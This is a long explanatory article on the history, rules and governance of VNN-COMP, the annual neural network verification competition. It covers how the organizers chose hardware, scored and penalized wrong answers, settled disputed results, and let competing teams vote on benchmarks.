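# The organizers and governance of VNN-COMP, the neural network verification competition

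## What VNN-COMP decides, and how two researchers started it (2019–2020)

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, is an annual contest between computer programs that try to prove that a neural network meets a stated requirement. University researchers have run it since 2020, alongside the International Conference on Computer-Aided Verification (CAV). Two people chaired the first edition, and the competition's website lists eleven organizers with assigned roles for 2026. The field is small and several organizers have also entered their own programs, so it matters who sets the rules and settles disputes over results.

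### What a verifier does

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into a few output numbers by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. Developers usually test a network by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Arnon and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is not enough, because the space of possible inputs is effectively infinite and a network that does well on a large sample may still fail on an input outside it. A verifier is a program that analyzes a whole region of inputs. The user supplies a specification, which consists of a set of allowed inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and the verifier tries to prove that every allowed input leads to an acceptable output.

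Take a network that reads handwritten digits and correctly labels one picture as a 7. It computes ten scores, one per digit, and its label is the digit with the highest score. The requirement might be that the label stays 7 however anyone alters the picture, so long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. If x is the original picture, x′ an altered one and N the network, the verifier has to show that

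$$\arg\max_i N(x')_i = 7 \quad \text{for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where the expression in double bars is the largest change to any single pixel. Trying the altered pictures one by one is hopeless. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, and if each could take only three brightness levels there would already be more than 10^370 versions.

An altered picture that stays within the limit and gets the label 1 is a counterexample. The competition's two definite answers can confuse a newcomer because they refer to counterexamples. "Sat", short for satisfiable, means that a counterexample exists and the requirement fails. "Unsat" means that none exists and the requirement holds. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that the organizers borrowed this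 convention from logic solvers. A tool may also run out of time and give neither answer.

A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat one. A tool that reports sat can provide the altered picture, and anyone can run the network on it. There is no such quick check for unsat, because a failed search for a counterexample does not prove that none exists. Brix and colleagues concede that the organizers generally know the true answer only when some tool has produced a valid counterexample.

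A single problem of this kind is called an instance and consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as a hundred pictures of digits for the same network, and counts as one unit in the scoring. Some benchmarks don't involve pictures, including ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft that recurs throughout the competition's history. *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, 2020) describes it as 45 small networks that stand in for a lookup table of several gigabytes. One requirement is that the network command a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

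### What somebody has to decide

Contests between verification tools go back to 1992, when researchers first held a competition between logic solvers. ETAPS, a group of European conferences on software science, points out that without competitions, readers would have only the comparisons that tool authors publish about their own work. Those are often biased, since the author picks both the settings and the test problems. A competition gives some of these choices to a jury or an organizing team.

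*TOOLympics 2019* (Bartocci, Beyer and colleagues, 2019), an overview of sixteen such competitions, lists the concerns that their organizers share, including the choice of benchmarks, the hardware, the ranking and the handling of incorrect results. For neural networks, the choice of benchmarks may be the most delicate, because many tools can handle only certain kinds of layer, so a benchmark can exclude a tool before it runs. Someone also has to set the scoring, including how many points a wrong answer loses and whether speed earns extra, and choose the machines, which can favor one technique over another. When one tool reports sat and another reports unsat on the same instance, one of them is wrong, and the ranking needs a rule for finding out which. Someone also has to pay for the computing and any prizes.

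### The 2019 symposium

A year before the first competition, the people who would face these decisions met at a symposium on the verification of neural networks, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted at Stanford University from March 25 to 27, 2019. Clark Barrett of Stanford and Alessio Lomuscio of Imperial College London chaired it. Researchers were publishing results in several separate communities, from formal verification to security, and the chairs wanted to bring them together. AAAI also listed "collecting community benchmarks" as an objective on the symposium's website.

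The two chairs, Barrett and Lomuscio, published their account in *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series* (Baldini, Barrett and colleagues, 2019). In the last session, participants discussed how to gather benchmarks in one standard format, modeled on SMT-LIB, a shared library of problems for logic solvers. Barrett and Armando Tacchella of the University of Genoa agreed to lead that effort. Barrett and Lomuscio mention no plan for a competition.

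On the competition's website, the VNN-COMP organizers nevertheless date the series from the symposium, writing "Since 2019" and "8 Years Running". Further down the same page, they call 2020 the inaugural competition and 2026 the seventh. The count reaches eight only if it includes the symposium, where nobody competed, though the community and the push for shared benchmarks arguably began there.

### Changliu Liu and Taylor Johnson

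The competition's two founders, Changliu Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and Taylor T. Johnson of Vanderbilt University, were speakers or authors at the symposium but did not chair it. The program in AAAI's *Verification of Neural Networks (VNN19)* (2019) lists their work back to back in the opening session, first a survey by Liu and four co-authors, then a paper by Johnson and two colleagues.

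In their survey, Liu and colleagues had already compared a range of published verification methods on a common set of problems, after rewriting them in one programming language. They sorted the methods by whether they track the reachable outputs layer by layer, treat the question as an optimization problem, or search for a violation. Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2019) presented the code as a library in *NeuralVerification.jl*, a machine learning workshop paper. These were teaching versions written by one team, whereas a competition would run the same kind of test on the original tools, operated by their own authors.

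Johnson brought experience of running a contest, along with NNV, a tool from Johnson's group at Vanderbilt. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes NNV as a Matlab toolbox that computes, one layer at a time, the exact set of outputs that a set of inputs can produce. If a network fails a requirement, NNV can construct the complete set of inputs that violate it.

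The contest was ARCH-COMP, which since 2017 has compared tools for verifying physical systems under software control, such as a car with adaptive cruise control. *ARCH-COMP Statutes* (Frehse, Althoff and colleagues, 2019) sets out its rules. Johnson helped write them, as did Stanley Bak, who later became an organizer of VNN-COMP. The statutes allow no ranking or scoring. Tool authors run their own experiments and submit the measurements. A jury made up of the organizers and one representative of each tool then approves the results, so the competitors in effect judge one another. The jury also defines the problems. It works by consensus where it can, and if that fails, the general chairs may decide "so that the competition can move forward".

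ARCH-COMP added a category for neural networks in 2019, and Johnson co-wrote its report. The first results illustrate how much the choice of problems matters. Three tools took part, on five benchmarks. NNV and Verisig each produced results on two, and Sherlock on four, three of which were named "Sherlock-Benchmark". Manzanas Lopez and colleagues wrote that they had made compromises to reach a consensus, and that some tools might benefit more than others. The tools were not ranked, so this did not affect any placings.

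A year later the category had grown to four tools and seven benchmarks but still had no ranking. The reasons Johnson and co-authors (2020) gave included the lack of a shared hardware platform.

VNN-COMP was set up to deal with neural networks alone, while the ARCH-COMP category deals with networks inside a control loop, where each output affects the network's next input. Johnson (2021) called the two complementary.

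### The call of February 2020

Liu and Johnson organized a follow-up workshop, planned for CAV in Los Angeles in July 2020, and made the competition part of it. They posted their first call for participants on the workshop's website, VNN20 (2020), on February 11. On February 28, Johnson sent a mailing list a fuller version signed by both, *VNN-COMP 2020 Call for Participation* (Johnson, 2020). The initial deadline for expressing interest was the next day, but the two chairs said teams could join later.

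They described the event as a friendly competition and promised that "there are no rankings in this iteration" because the field was in its infancy. The purpose was to share and standardize benchmarks and to learn which methods worked on which problems. They invited tool developers, sponsors, and people who could offer only a network and a requirement to verify. If a sponsor came forward, there might be an award for the best results, chosen partly on community feedback.

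Liu and Johnson wrote little in the call about who would make decisions. They described the mechanisms as "community driven", like those of ARCH-COMP and of SV-COMP, an older competition for software verifiers. Benchmark selection would be "similar to the benchmark jury selection in related competitions". They named no jury and gave no procedure for settling disagreements among participants, though the ARCH-COMP statutes that Johnson had co-written a year earlier had both. The call reads more like an invitation to help design a competition than a set of rules, and the chairs asked for suggestions several times.

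The two models also differ in who runs the tools. Abate, Althoff and colleagues explain in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems* that SV-COMP participants submit their tools and the organizers run them on problems the participants have not seen. In ARCH-COMP, participants run the tools themselves. Liu and Johnson said on the workshop's website that they expected a process like ARCH-COMP's, and the 2020 competition followed one.

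Participants had until the end of March to settle the categories, until the end of April to agree on benchmarks, and until the end of June to finish their results. By the next workshop announcement, on March 31, the pandemic had made a meeting in Los Angeles unlikely. The workshop moved online, and the competition needed no meeting because the teams worked remotely anyway.

### The first edition

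Before the pandemic, eighteen participants had intended to enter, according to the list in Bak's slides. Eight tools finished, including Johnson's NNV and Bak's nnenum. Two of the others, Venus and VeriNet, came from the same group at Imperial College London, though Brix and colleagues count eight teams.

Of the five benchmarks, one was ACAS Xu, three used networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and one used networks that classify the small color photographs of CIFAR-10. Only one team attempted all five, and the average was three. Liu and Johnson had named ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR in their call as the benchmarks they anticipated, and no other sources were added. This may reflect how much the chairs' initial list shaped a process they described as community driven. The evidence is weak, though, because these were the field's standard test problems and a free vote might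 well have produced the same list.

Competitors supplied some of the material. The Imperial group, SAIL (2020), reported that it had entered two tools and contributed three of the MNIST networks. This was simply helpful, since no ranking was at stake.

Each team ran its tool on its own computers. According to Brix and colleagues, the machines had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 gigabytes of memory, and the differences made the reported results "incomparable". The number of problems solved, like the running times, depends partly on the hardware, because every instance has a time limit. A tool that timed out on a small machine might have finished on one with ten times the processors.

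Because there were no points, the two chairs needed no scoring rule or penalty for wrong answers. A contradiction between two tools would have been worth investigating, but there was no ranking for it to affect. The teams used machines they already had, so there was no central computing bill. NNV took part, but without a ranking, Johnson's role as chair could not help it win a prize. The chairs still had to recruit teams, collect networks and specifications in one place, and write up what the teams sent in. They set aside 25 minutes in the VNN workshop program on July 21, 2020 for the report, discussion and future plans. The report was never formally published. The organizers' later website, VNN-COMP (2025), lists it as "Overleaf only", meaning that it exists as a shared document on an online writing platform.

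Although the first iteration had no rankings, participants still compared their tools. SAIL announced in July that both of its tools were "among the top-performing in several benchmarks". In a talk later that year, Bak showed the results of the six tools that had tackled the 186 ACAS Xu problems and pointed out "Our Tool" among them. Readers could not tell whether a tool did better because of its method or because it ran on a more powerful computer. Liu and Johnson had promised to go without rankings for only one iteration. *Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the organizers ran every tool themselves on rented machines for the second.

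## Rankings, common hardware and a larger team (2021–2023)

Once the organizers ran the tools themselves and ranked them, their decisions on hardware, scoring and disputed answers could lower a team's ranking. Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, who wrote nnenum, joined Liu and Johnson as an organizer for the 2021 edition. All three also belonged to teams that competed that year.

### The procedure in 2021

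Most of the discussion took place in public. Bak hosted a GitHub repository for the competition, with separate threads for the rules, the benchmarks and tool submissions. According to Bak and colleagues, the discussion of the rules ended in March and teams proposed benchmarks in April and May. On June 1 all participants met online to agree on the rules and benchmarks. The rules had been settled in outline for two months, so the participants probably confirmed more than they changed. Twelve teams submitted tools by the end of June, and the organizers spent two weeks running them.

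The organizers chose the hardware themselves. After comparing several options, they rented machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A gift from the Lu Jin Family Foundation paid for the machines and cash prizes. Each team could pick one of two machines, each costing about $3 an hour. One had 48 virtual processors and no graphics processor (GPU), while the other had a GPU but only 8 virtual processors.

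Using equally priced machines made the comparison much fairer than in 2020, but the choice of machines still favored some tools. ERAN, a tool from ETH Zurich and the University of Illinois, needed both a strong GPU and strong CPUs, and its team reported that the GPU machine held it back. Other teams also asked for a machine with both. In 2022 the organizers added one with a GPU and 32 virtual CPUs.

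The scoring favored tools that could handle many benchmarks. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received 100 and the others received proportionally fewer, and the final score was the sum over all benchmarks. A tool that could not handle a benchmark's networks therefore lost up to 100 points. Bak's nnenum had the best score on ACAS Xu but attempted few other benchmarks, and finished eighth overall.

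Before publishing the scores, the organizers sent each team its own results for review, and sometimes reran a benchmark as a result. The review let teams catch mistakes in the evaluation, which mattered more now that they no longer ran their own tools.

### A shared third place

The organizers had not expected contradictory answers to be a problem. In 2021 a tool that answered sat did not have to provide a counterexample, so when another tool answered unsat on the same instance, nobody could simply check which was right. Bak and colleagues considered two ways to decide. One was a majority vote among the tools. The other, which they called "odd-one-out", was to count a tool as wrong only if it alone contradicted all the others, and to ignore the instance if the split was more even or only two tools answered.

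Brix and colleagues later wrote that a majority vote determined which results counted as correct in 2021. But in the original report, Bak and colleagues considered both majority voting and odd-one-out for the overall ranking, and used odd-one-out for the scores they published on each benchmark.

When tools disagreed, the organizers relied on the majority answer. Many of the tools share ideas or even code, so a majority was weaker evidence than it would have been if they failed independently. Debona, from RWTH Aachen University, began as a modified copy of Imperial College's VeriNet. The University of Oxford's OVAL used a technique that the team behind α,β-CROWN, another competitor, had developed. A flaw in a shared technique could lead several tools to the same wrong answer, and they would outnumber the one tool that had found a real counterexample. Bak and colleagues acknowledged that the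 tool in the minority might have been right.

α,β-CROWN, from a team spread over several American universities, came first and VeriNet second. Third place was between ERAN and OVAL, and depended partly on how the organizers measured startup time, the several seconds a tool can need to load its software and gain access to a GPU. The fastest tool on each instance earned two bonus points and the second fastest earned one, so the organizers timed each tool on trivial networks and subtracted the result from its running times.

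ERAN's startup took 3.7 seconds without the GPU and 7.1 seconds with it. When the organizers subtracted a single startup time for each tool, OVAL led ERAN by 582.0 points to 581.1. ERAN led by 643.4 to 581.8 when they instead subtracted the startup time for the mode the tool had used. With a single startup time, the order could also change depending on how contradictions were settled.

The organizers gave both teams third place. This was probably the fairest solution, because they already knew which team each rule would favor, so choosing a rule would also have meant choosing which team placed third.

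### Two new organizers and a burden of proof

Two of the previous year's competitors joined the organizers in 2022. Christopher Brix of RWTH Aachen University had co-written Debona, and Mark Niklas Müller of ETH Zurich had been on the ERAN team. The competition's website, VNN-COMP (2022), lists them with Bak, Liu and Johnson. Brix and Müller shared first authorship of that year's report. Both entered tools again, and Müller's new one, MN-BaB, came second.

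The rules in force were in the GitHub threads and the report. The website was unreliable on the rules because it still carried the 2020 promise not to rank the tools, even though the same page congratulated the top three teams. The organizers used the website to ask outsiders to "help audit" the published results.

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022) describes how the organizers stopped resolving disagreements between tools by counting how many gave each answer. Under the new rule, when tools disagreed, a sat answer counted as correct if and only if the tool had produced a valid counterexample in a standard file format, which the organizers introduced that year.

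Suppose five tools examine the picture of a 7 from the earlier example. Tools A, B and C answer unsat, while D and E answer sat. Leaving speed bonuses aside, they would score as follows:

| Rule | A, B and C (unsat) | D and E (sat) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +10 each | −100 each |
| Odd-one-out | instance ignored | instance ignored |
| Burden of proof, both counterexamples valid | −100 each | +10 each |
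| Burden of proof, neither counterexample valid | +10 each | −100 each |

If D and E each supply an altered picture that stays within the limit and that the network labels as a 1, they are right despite the three votes against them. A majority vote would have penalized them 100 points for finding a real error.

The rule requires evidence only for sat answers. An unsat answer stands unless another tool finds a counterexample, so the organizers depend on competitors to expose one another's wrong unsat answers. Brix and colleagues pointed out that if a benchmark contained no sat instances, a tool could answer unsat every time without doing any work, and nobody could show that it was unsound.

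The organizers applied the new rule even to the winner, α,β-CROWN. On one instance the tool correctly returned sat, but the submitted version had not saved the counterexample, so it received the penalty. The penalty did not affect the ranking, because α,β-CROWN won by more than 250 points.

### The price of a wrong answer

In 2021 and 2022 a correct answer was normally worth 10 points and a wrong one cost 100, so a single mistake cancelled ten correct answers. A tool that ran out of time scored nothing. A team could in principle program its tool to guess when time was running short, and the penalty determines whether that would pay. If p is the probability that the guess is right, the expected gain is

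$$10p - 100(1-p)$$

which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. In 2023 the organizers raised the penalty to 150 points, where it has stayed. The threshold is now 15/16, or about 94%. A verifier is supposed to give a definite answer only when it has a proof or a counterexample, and the penalty makes most other strategies a losing bet.

The penalty for wrong answers is a weaker deterrent in practice, since a wrong unsat answer goes unpenalized if no other tool refutes it. In 2021, the organizers also limited a tool's losses by counting a negative total on a benchmark as zero. Marabou, a tool from a group that included Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, contradicted the other tools 26 times on a benchmark from Johnson's group and scored −2,260 points there. Under this rule, it lost only the points it might have earned on that benchmark, and it finished fifth overall.

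A year later CGDTest, from the University of Waterloo, also finished fifth, with 41 wrong answers. Müller and colleagues noted that it had often answered unsat when other tools could find counterexamples. This is awkward for a competition whose entrants are supposed to provide guarantees, and it suggests that a 100-point penalty was not enough to push an unreliable tool down the ranking. If a negative benchmark total still counts as zero, a higher penalty does much less to a tool whose mistakes cluster in a single benchmark than to one that makes a few scattered mistakes.

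### Brix's platform

In 2021 the organizers installed every tool by hand. Each team supplied scripts to install and run its tool, but according to Brix and colleagues, these often failed at first, and the organizers and teams had to go back and forth to find the fault. The organizers also had to set up commercial software licenses for some tools.

For 2022 the organizers automated this work with a web platform on Brix's own website. A team entered the address of its code, the exact version to use and a script for any remaining steps, such as obtaining a license. The platform started a fresh AWS machine, installed the tool, ran it on the chosen benchmarks and shut the machine down. The team could follow the output live and correct its own errors without waiting for an organizer. Benchmarks went through the same system.

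Teams could run as many tests as they needed, free of charge, on the same types of machine that the organizers used for the final evaluation. The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, which develops the competing tools ERAN and MN-BaB, covered the cost. There is no sign that this gave the lab any influence over the results, but it meant that a service every team used depended on one competitor's willingness to pay for it.

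Automation made it easier to submit a tool, but building one that could handle the benchmarks remained hard. In 2022, 18 tools registered and 11 reached the evaluation, compared with 15 and 13 in 2021. Brix and colleagues suspected that the effort of supporting so many kinds of network was discouraging new teams.

### Who could propose a benchmark

In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. The proposer set the time limit for each instance, up to a total of six hours. Competing teams supplied seven of the eight scored benchmarks, and the eighth was ACAS Xu.

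The 2021 scores give little evidence that teams proposed benchmarks to suit their own tools. Of the seven teams, only α,β-CROWN and OVAL came first on their own benchmark, and α,β-CROWN also won the other five. Marabou scored 45% of the winner's points on its team's benchmark, and Johnson's NNV scored none on its group's. A benchmark could still help its proposer if other tools could not handle it. Only four tools produced results on the α,β-CROWN team's benchmark, which used residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. The team said it wanted to encourage more general tools.

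The organizers also tried to stop teams from preparing for particular instances. In 2021 they encouraged everyone who proposed a benchmark to include a script that would generate new random instances for the final evaluation, and in 2022 they required one. Teams could still adjust their tools to the benchmark as a whole.

From 2022 each team could submit or endorse up to two benchmarks. Endorsement let companies contribute networks to verify without entering a tool. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict how much working life an aircraft component has left, and Chongqing Changan Automobile contributed networks that detect cars in photographs. The tool teams still controlled access, because an outsider needed one of them to endorse its benchmark.

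The 2022 competition had twelve scored benchmarks. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) describes ten scored and four unscored benchmarks but gives no rule for admitting a benchmark or deciding whether to score it. Whoever decided which ones to score had considerable influence, since each scored benchmark was worth up to 100 points. Participants have voted on this since 2024.

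### The 2023 team

The 2023 report lists four authors, Brix, Bak, Liu and Johnson, but not Müller. An award certificate that VNN-COMP (2023) issued on July 18 bears their names and that of David Shriver, whom the conference profile *David Shriver* describes as a research scientist at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Shriver had entered a tool in 2021, like Brix and Müller before they became organizers. The certificate suggests that he helped to organize the 2023 edition without co-writing the report. The award went to researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory for an outstanding benchmark, so by then the organizers were rewarding benchmark contributors as well as tool developers.

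The 2023 organizers dropped the speed bonus, so every correct answer within the time limit earned the same 10 points. This made another dispute over startup time, like the one between ERAN and OVAL, unlikely.

A tool that found a counterexample was supposed to report both the altered input and the network's output for it. Some tools left out the output, and others gave one that differed from the organizers' own calculation. The rules did not make clear how to handle these cases, so the organizers decided to ignore the reported outputs, run the network on each input themselves and judge the counterexample by the result.

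This was a sensible solution, because the input is what matters and anyone can recompute the output from it. But the organizers had to interpret an unclear rule after seeing the tools' answers, and Brix had by then joined α,β-CROWN, the winning team. The counterexample rule had removed most of the judgment from disputes, but someone still had to decide which counterexamples were valid. Numerical rounding raised the same problem in 2026.

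### Proposals for later editions

In June 2023, Brix and the other four organizers of 2022 published a journal article reviewing the first three editions. Several of their proposals would have changed how the competition works. Müller and colleagues had already listed some of these in the 2022 report, including less tuning and stricter soundness checks, and the 2023 report repeated the list.

Many successful tools combine several methods with a large number of settings, and teams may choose different settings for each benchmark. The results therefore show what a tool can do when its authors tune it, and an engineer with a new network and no inside knowledge may do much worse. Brix and colleagues suggested restricting tuning on some or all benchmarks, perhaps by generating random networks as well as random specifications, so that teams would have to write tools that adjust themselves. *The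 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) sets no such limit in its rules, and tool authors still supply their own settings.

Another idea was to accept tools all year round, which Brix's platform made technically possible. The record of the best available methods would then have been updated continuously instead of annually. However, the organizers saw that teams could tune their tools on instances that were already public, and that somebody would have to pay for the computing. In 2026 the competition still had a single deadline, in July. By then the organizers had published the platform's code so that teams could run practice tests on their own servers, which eases the cost problem but does not provide a year-round ranking.

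Brix and colleagues suggested several ways to catch unsound tools. The organizers could require a certain share of sat instances in every benchmark to expose tools that always answer unsat. They could also design a benchmark to reveal rounding errors, or create a category in which tools earn credit for unsat proofs that others can check. Such proofs would fill the main gap in the burden-of-proof rule. By 2026 the organizers had tightened the checks on counterexamples, but the rules still awarded 10 points for an unsat answer without requiring a proof.

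## Participants vote on benchmarks and the committee gets assigned roles (2024–2025)

In 2024 the organizers let the teams that enter tools vote on which benchmarks count toward the main ranking. This was a response to a complaint that some benchmarks were keeping teams away. In 2025 the organizers divided their own work among eleven people with named roles.

### From old and new benchmarks to a vote

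The organizers first planned two tracks, one for benchmarks from earlier editions and one for new ones, which Johnson (2024) announced that February in *VNN-COMP'24 Call for Participation*. Some teams had been unable to enter in 2023 because many proposed benchmarks used new kinds of network and there was too little time to extend their tools. The 2024 schedule was also tight, with less than eight weeks between the deadline for new benchmarks and the deadline for tools. A track of familiar benchmarks would have given these teams a way to compete.

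Johnson left the details to the rules discussion. By the summer there were still two tracks, but a benchmark's age no longer determined its track. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes a regular track and an extended track, with participants voting on which benchmarks went in each. The February schedule had no date for a vote, so the idea probably came up during the rules discussion.

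Voting addresses the complaint better than dividing benchmarks by age, because most tools can be unable to handle an old benchmark, while a new one can consist of simple networks that every tool can read. The teams know which benchmarks most tools can handle. But they can also use a vote to their own advantage, which they can't do with a benchmark's age.

### How the vote works

Participants discuss the proposed benchmarks in a public GitHub thread. After the discussion, the organizers open an online ballot for the tool teams.

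In 2025, the VNN-COMP organizers asked on the competition website for one ballot per tool team, so Sarthak Das, who entered SobolBox alone, had the same say as the eight members of the α,β-CROWN team. A benchmark goes into the regular track if at least 50% of the tool participants vote for it. A benchmark with fewer votes, but at least one, goes into the extended track, which is ranked separately. A benchmark with no votes would not be scored, but this has not happened so far.

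The report on the following edition, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, gives the same thresholds, as do Ladner and colleagues for 2026. The regular track has doubled in size since the first vote:

| Edition | Teams that submitted tools | Half of the teams | Regular track | Extended track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
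| 2024 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| 2025 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 9 |
| 2026 | 11 | 6 | 24 | 6 |

The threshold in each year may have differed slightly from these figures, because the vote is held several weeks before tools are due and a team can drop out in between. In 2026 the eleven teams entered 13 tools, since two teams entered two each. A threshold of half the tools would have been seven votes, but Ladner and colleagues write that the extended track required a vote from "at least one team", which suggests that the organizers still counted teams rather than tools.

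Each team can evidently support many benchmarks. With eleven teams, the 24 regular benchmarks of 2026 needed at least six votes each and the six extended ones at least one each, for a total of at least 150 votes, or nearly 14 per team. If the 50% threshold refers to all participants, as the reports say, not voting has the same effect as voting no. With eleven teams and only eight ballots, a benchmark would still need six votes.

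A benchmark needs only one vote to enter the extended track, so a team can enter its own without any other team's support. Unsurprisingly, every benchmark has received a vote. An outsider needs to convince one team, much as under the endorsement rule of 2022. Each benchmark in the extended track carries up to 100 points, and with six benchmarks in 2026, each accounted for a sixth of the track's maximum score. In the regular track, each accounted for only a twenty-fourth, and a team needed five others to agree to include its benchmark.

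### How much the selection mattered in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2026 with 2344.0 points. Vibecheck, a new tool from Bak's group at Stony Brook, came second with 2278.6. The gap of 65.4 points is smaller than the 100 points that one benchmark can carry, so in principle a single benchmark could have decided the winner.

No single benchmark decided which of the two tools won. They were furthest apart on a benchmark of networks that recognize traffic signs, where α,β-CROWN scored 38.9 points more, but it would have won without that benchmark too. Each benchmark is scored independently, so leaving one out removes only the difference between the two tools on that benchmark. To reverse the order, the teams would have had to leave out at least four of the benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN did better.

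However, the vote had changed the regular track by more than that since 2025. All 16 of the 2025 regular benchmarks returned. Seven others moved up from the extended track, and one was new. Adding up the differences for each group gives the following:

| Benchmarks in the 2026 regular track | Number | α,β-CROWN's lead over Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|
| In the regular track in 2025 | 16 | −9.9 |
| In the extended track in 2025 | 7 | +61.9 |
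| New in 2026 | 1 | +13.2 |

The total differs from 65.4 by 0.2 because the published scores are rounded. If the regular track had stayed as it was in 2025 and both tools had performed as they did, Vibecheck would have won it by about ten points. But both teams might have spent their time differently if other benchmarks had counted.

There is no sign that anyone arranged this. The traffic sign benchmark, which contributed most to the lead, came from two researchers at the West University of Timișoara who did not enter a tool. Bak proposed VGGNet16, a very large image classifier and another of the seven benchmarks that moved up, and his group's tool lost 11.1 points to α,β-CROWN on it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, alone or with collaborators, but scored about two points less than Vibecheck across the ones it proposed.

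α,β-CROWN also won the extended track, by 600.0 points to 574.0. Across all 30 benchmarks it led by 91.4 points, so it had the better overall result however one divides them. But the winner of the regular track can depend on where the teams draw the line between the tracks, at least when two tools are this close.

### Should competitors choose?

The best argument for the vote is that it can keep benchmarks that few tools can handle out of the regular track. Such a benchmark shows little about how the tools compare, and every other team misses out on up to 100 points. In 2026, for example, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck scored on one of the extended benchmarks. In the regular track, that benchmark would have widened the gap between these two and the other tools, mostly because the others could not process it.

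Tool developers are good judges of whether a benchmark is relevant, since they know which problems are trivial and which are beyond current methods. Several organizers also enter tools, so it is better that they do not choose the benchmarks alone.

Teams may vote for benchmarks that suit their own tools. The same people often propose the benchmarks, vote on them and then compete. Members of teams that competed in 2026 proposed at least 13 of that year's 24 regular benchmarks.

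Some evidence suggests that teams vote for benchmarks their tools can handle. In 2026 the organizers introduced a new version of VNN-LIB, the file format for specifications, which can express requirements that the old version could not. Four benchmarks came only in the new version, and all four ended up in the extended track. The teams may have been sensibly cautious about a format that was only months old, or they may have been protecting their scores, and the votes don't distinguish between these explanations.

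Other results suggest that teams don't vote purely out of self-interest. The traffic sign benchmark needed at least six votes, yet only three tools, from three different teams, scored any points on it. If the voters were the eleven teams that later entered, at least three of them voted for a benchmark on which they scored nothing. By the same reasoning, at least two teams did so with VGGNet16. These teams may have hoped to add support in time or thought the problem was important.

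The vote may be worse at removing benchmarks that have become too easy. A team has little reason to vote against a benchmark that its tool solves completely, and none of the 16 regular benchmarks of 2025 dropped out. In 2026 the top two tools both scored 100 on 13 of the 24 benchmarks. Nine tools scored 100 on one of these, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft. Such benchmarks still separate the weaker tools from the rest, but they don't help rank the leading ones.

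### Voting, commenting and deciding in 2025

The vote is one step in a process that runs from February to July, and participants have less formal power over the other steps. In 2025 the organizers opened registration on February 8. They published draft rules on March 3 and invited comments in the document or in a GitHub thread. On April 3 they held an online kickoff meeting to discuss the rules, with the link sent to everyone who had registered. The rules were due to be final on May 1.

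Participants could therefore argue about the rules in three places, but the organizers wrote the draft and settled the final text without a participant vote. In *VNN-COMP'24 Final Call for Participation*, Johnson (2024) had told teams that they could join later, but should register that week if they wanted to help finalize the rules and benchmarks.

Benchmark proposals were due on May 8. *VNN-COMP'25 Call for Participation* (Johnson, 2025), sent out in March, now listed a separate date for the vote, June 2. The ballot opened on June 10 instead, and the organizers announced the final tracks on June 21, with a link to the voting results on GitHub. They also moved the tool deadline from June 30 to July 13, and then to July 14 because of problems with the submission system. Teams had about three weeks to adapt their tools after learning which benchmarks would count in which ranking.

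The later deadline left the organizers only eight days to run the tools before presenting the results on July 22 at the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which now hosts the competition alongside CAV. Running the tools in 2021 had taken two weeks. One of the eight teams withdrew during the evaluation.

The organizers alone set these dates and chose the hardware, staying with AWS. They are also responsible for applying the rules, but have not always done so strictly. Ladner and colleagues list two regular benchmarks in 2026 with total time limits of 15.0 and 11.5 hours, above the six-hour maximum.

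After the results were out, participants could again comment but not vote. Tool and benchmark authors wrote their own descriptions for the report and could check the rest of the draft. When a question arose in 2025 about how precisely a counterexample must violate a specification, the organizers decided to publish two sets of results. In November, Wu (2025, *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*) told participants about this decision and gave them until the end of the week to request changes to the report.

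### From four authors to eleven organizers

Brix, Bak, Johnson and Haoze Wu wrote the 2024 report. The first three had written the previous one with Liu, who was no longer an author. Wu, of Amherst College, was new and had worked on Marabou, which came third that year.

In October 2024 these four were checking some of the published results after feedback from participants, collecting text for the report and planning the next edition. Johnson (2024) wrote in a message to the mailing list, *VNN-COMP'24 Report*, that they were "particularly interested in additional people joining the organizing team". The website for the 2025 edition already listed "adding organizers" among the planned changes and asked volunteers to contact Johnson. The calls for participation of February 2024 and March 2025 ended with similar but less urgent invitations.

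The organizers thus recruit by open invitation, and this one worked. Eleven people organized the 2025 edition:

| Role in 2025 | Organizers |
|---|---|
| General chairs | Stanley Bak (Stony Brook University) and Taylor T. Johnson (Vanderbilt University) |
| Evaluation chairs | Christopher Brix and, for the backend, Konstantin Kaulen (both RWTH Aachen University); for the frontend, Lukas Koller and Tobias Ladner (both Technical University of Munich) |
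| Benchmark chairs | Thomas Flinkow (Maynooth University) and Edoardo Manino (University of Manchester) |
| Report chairs | Hai Duong (George Mason University) and Haoze Wu (Amherst College) |
| Chair of the program committee for contribution papers | ThanhVu H. Nguyen (George Mason University) |

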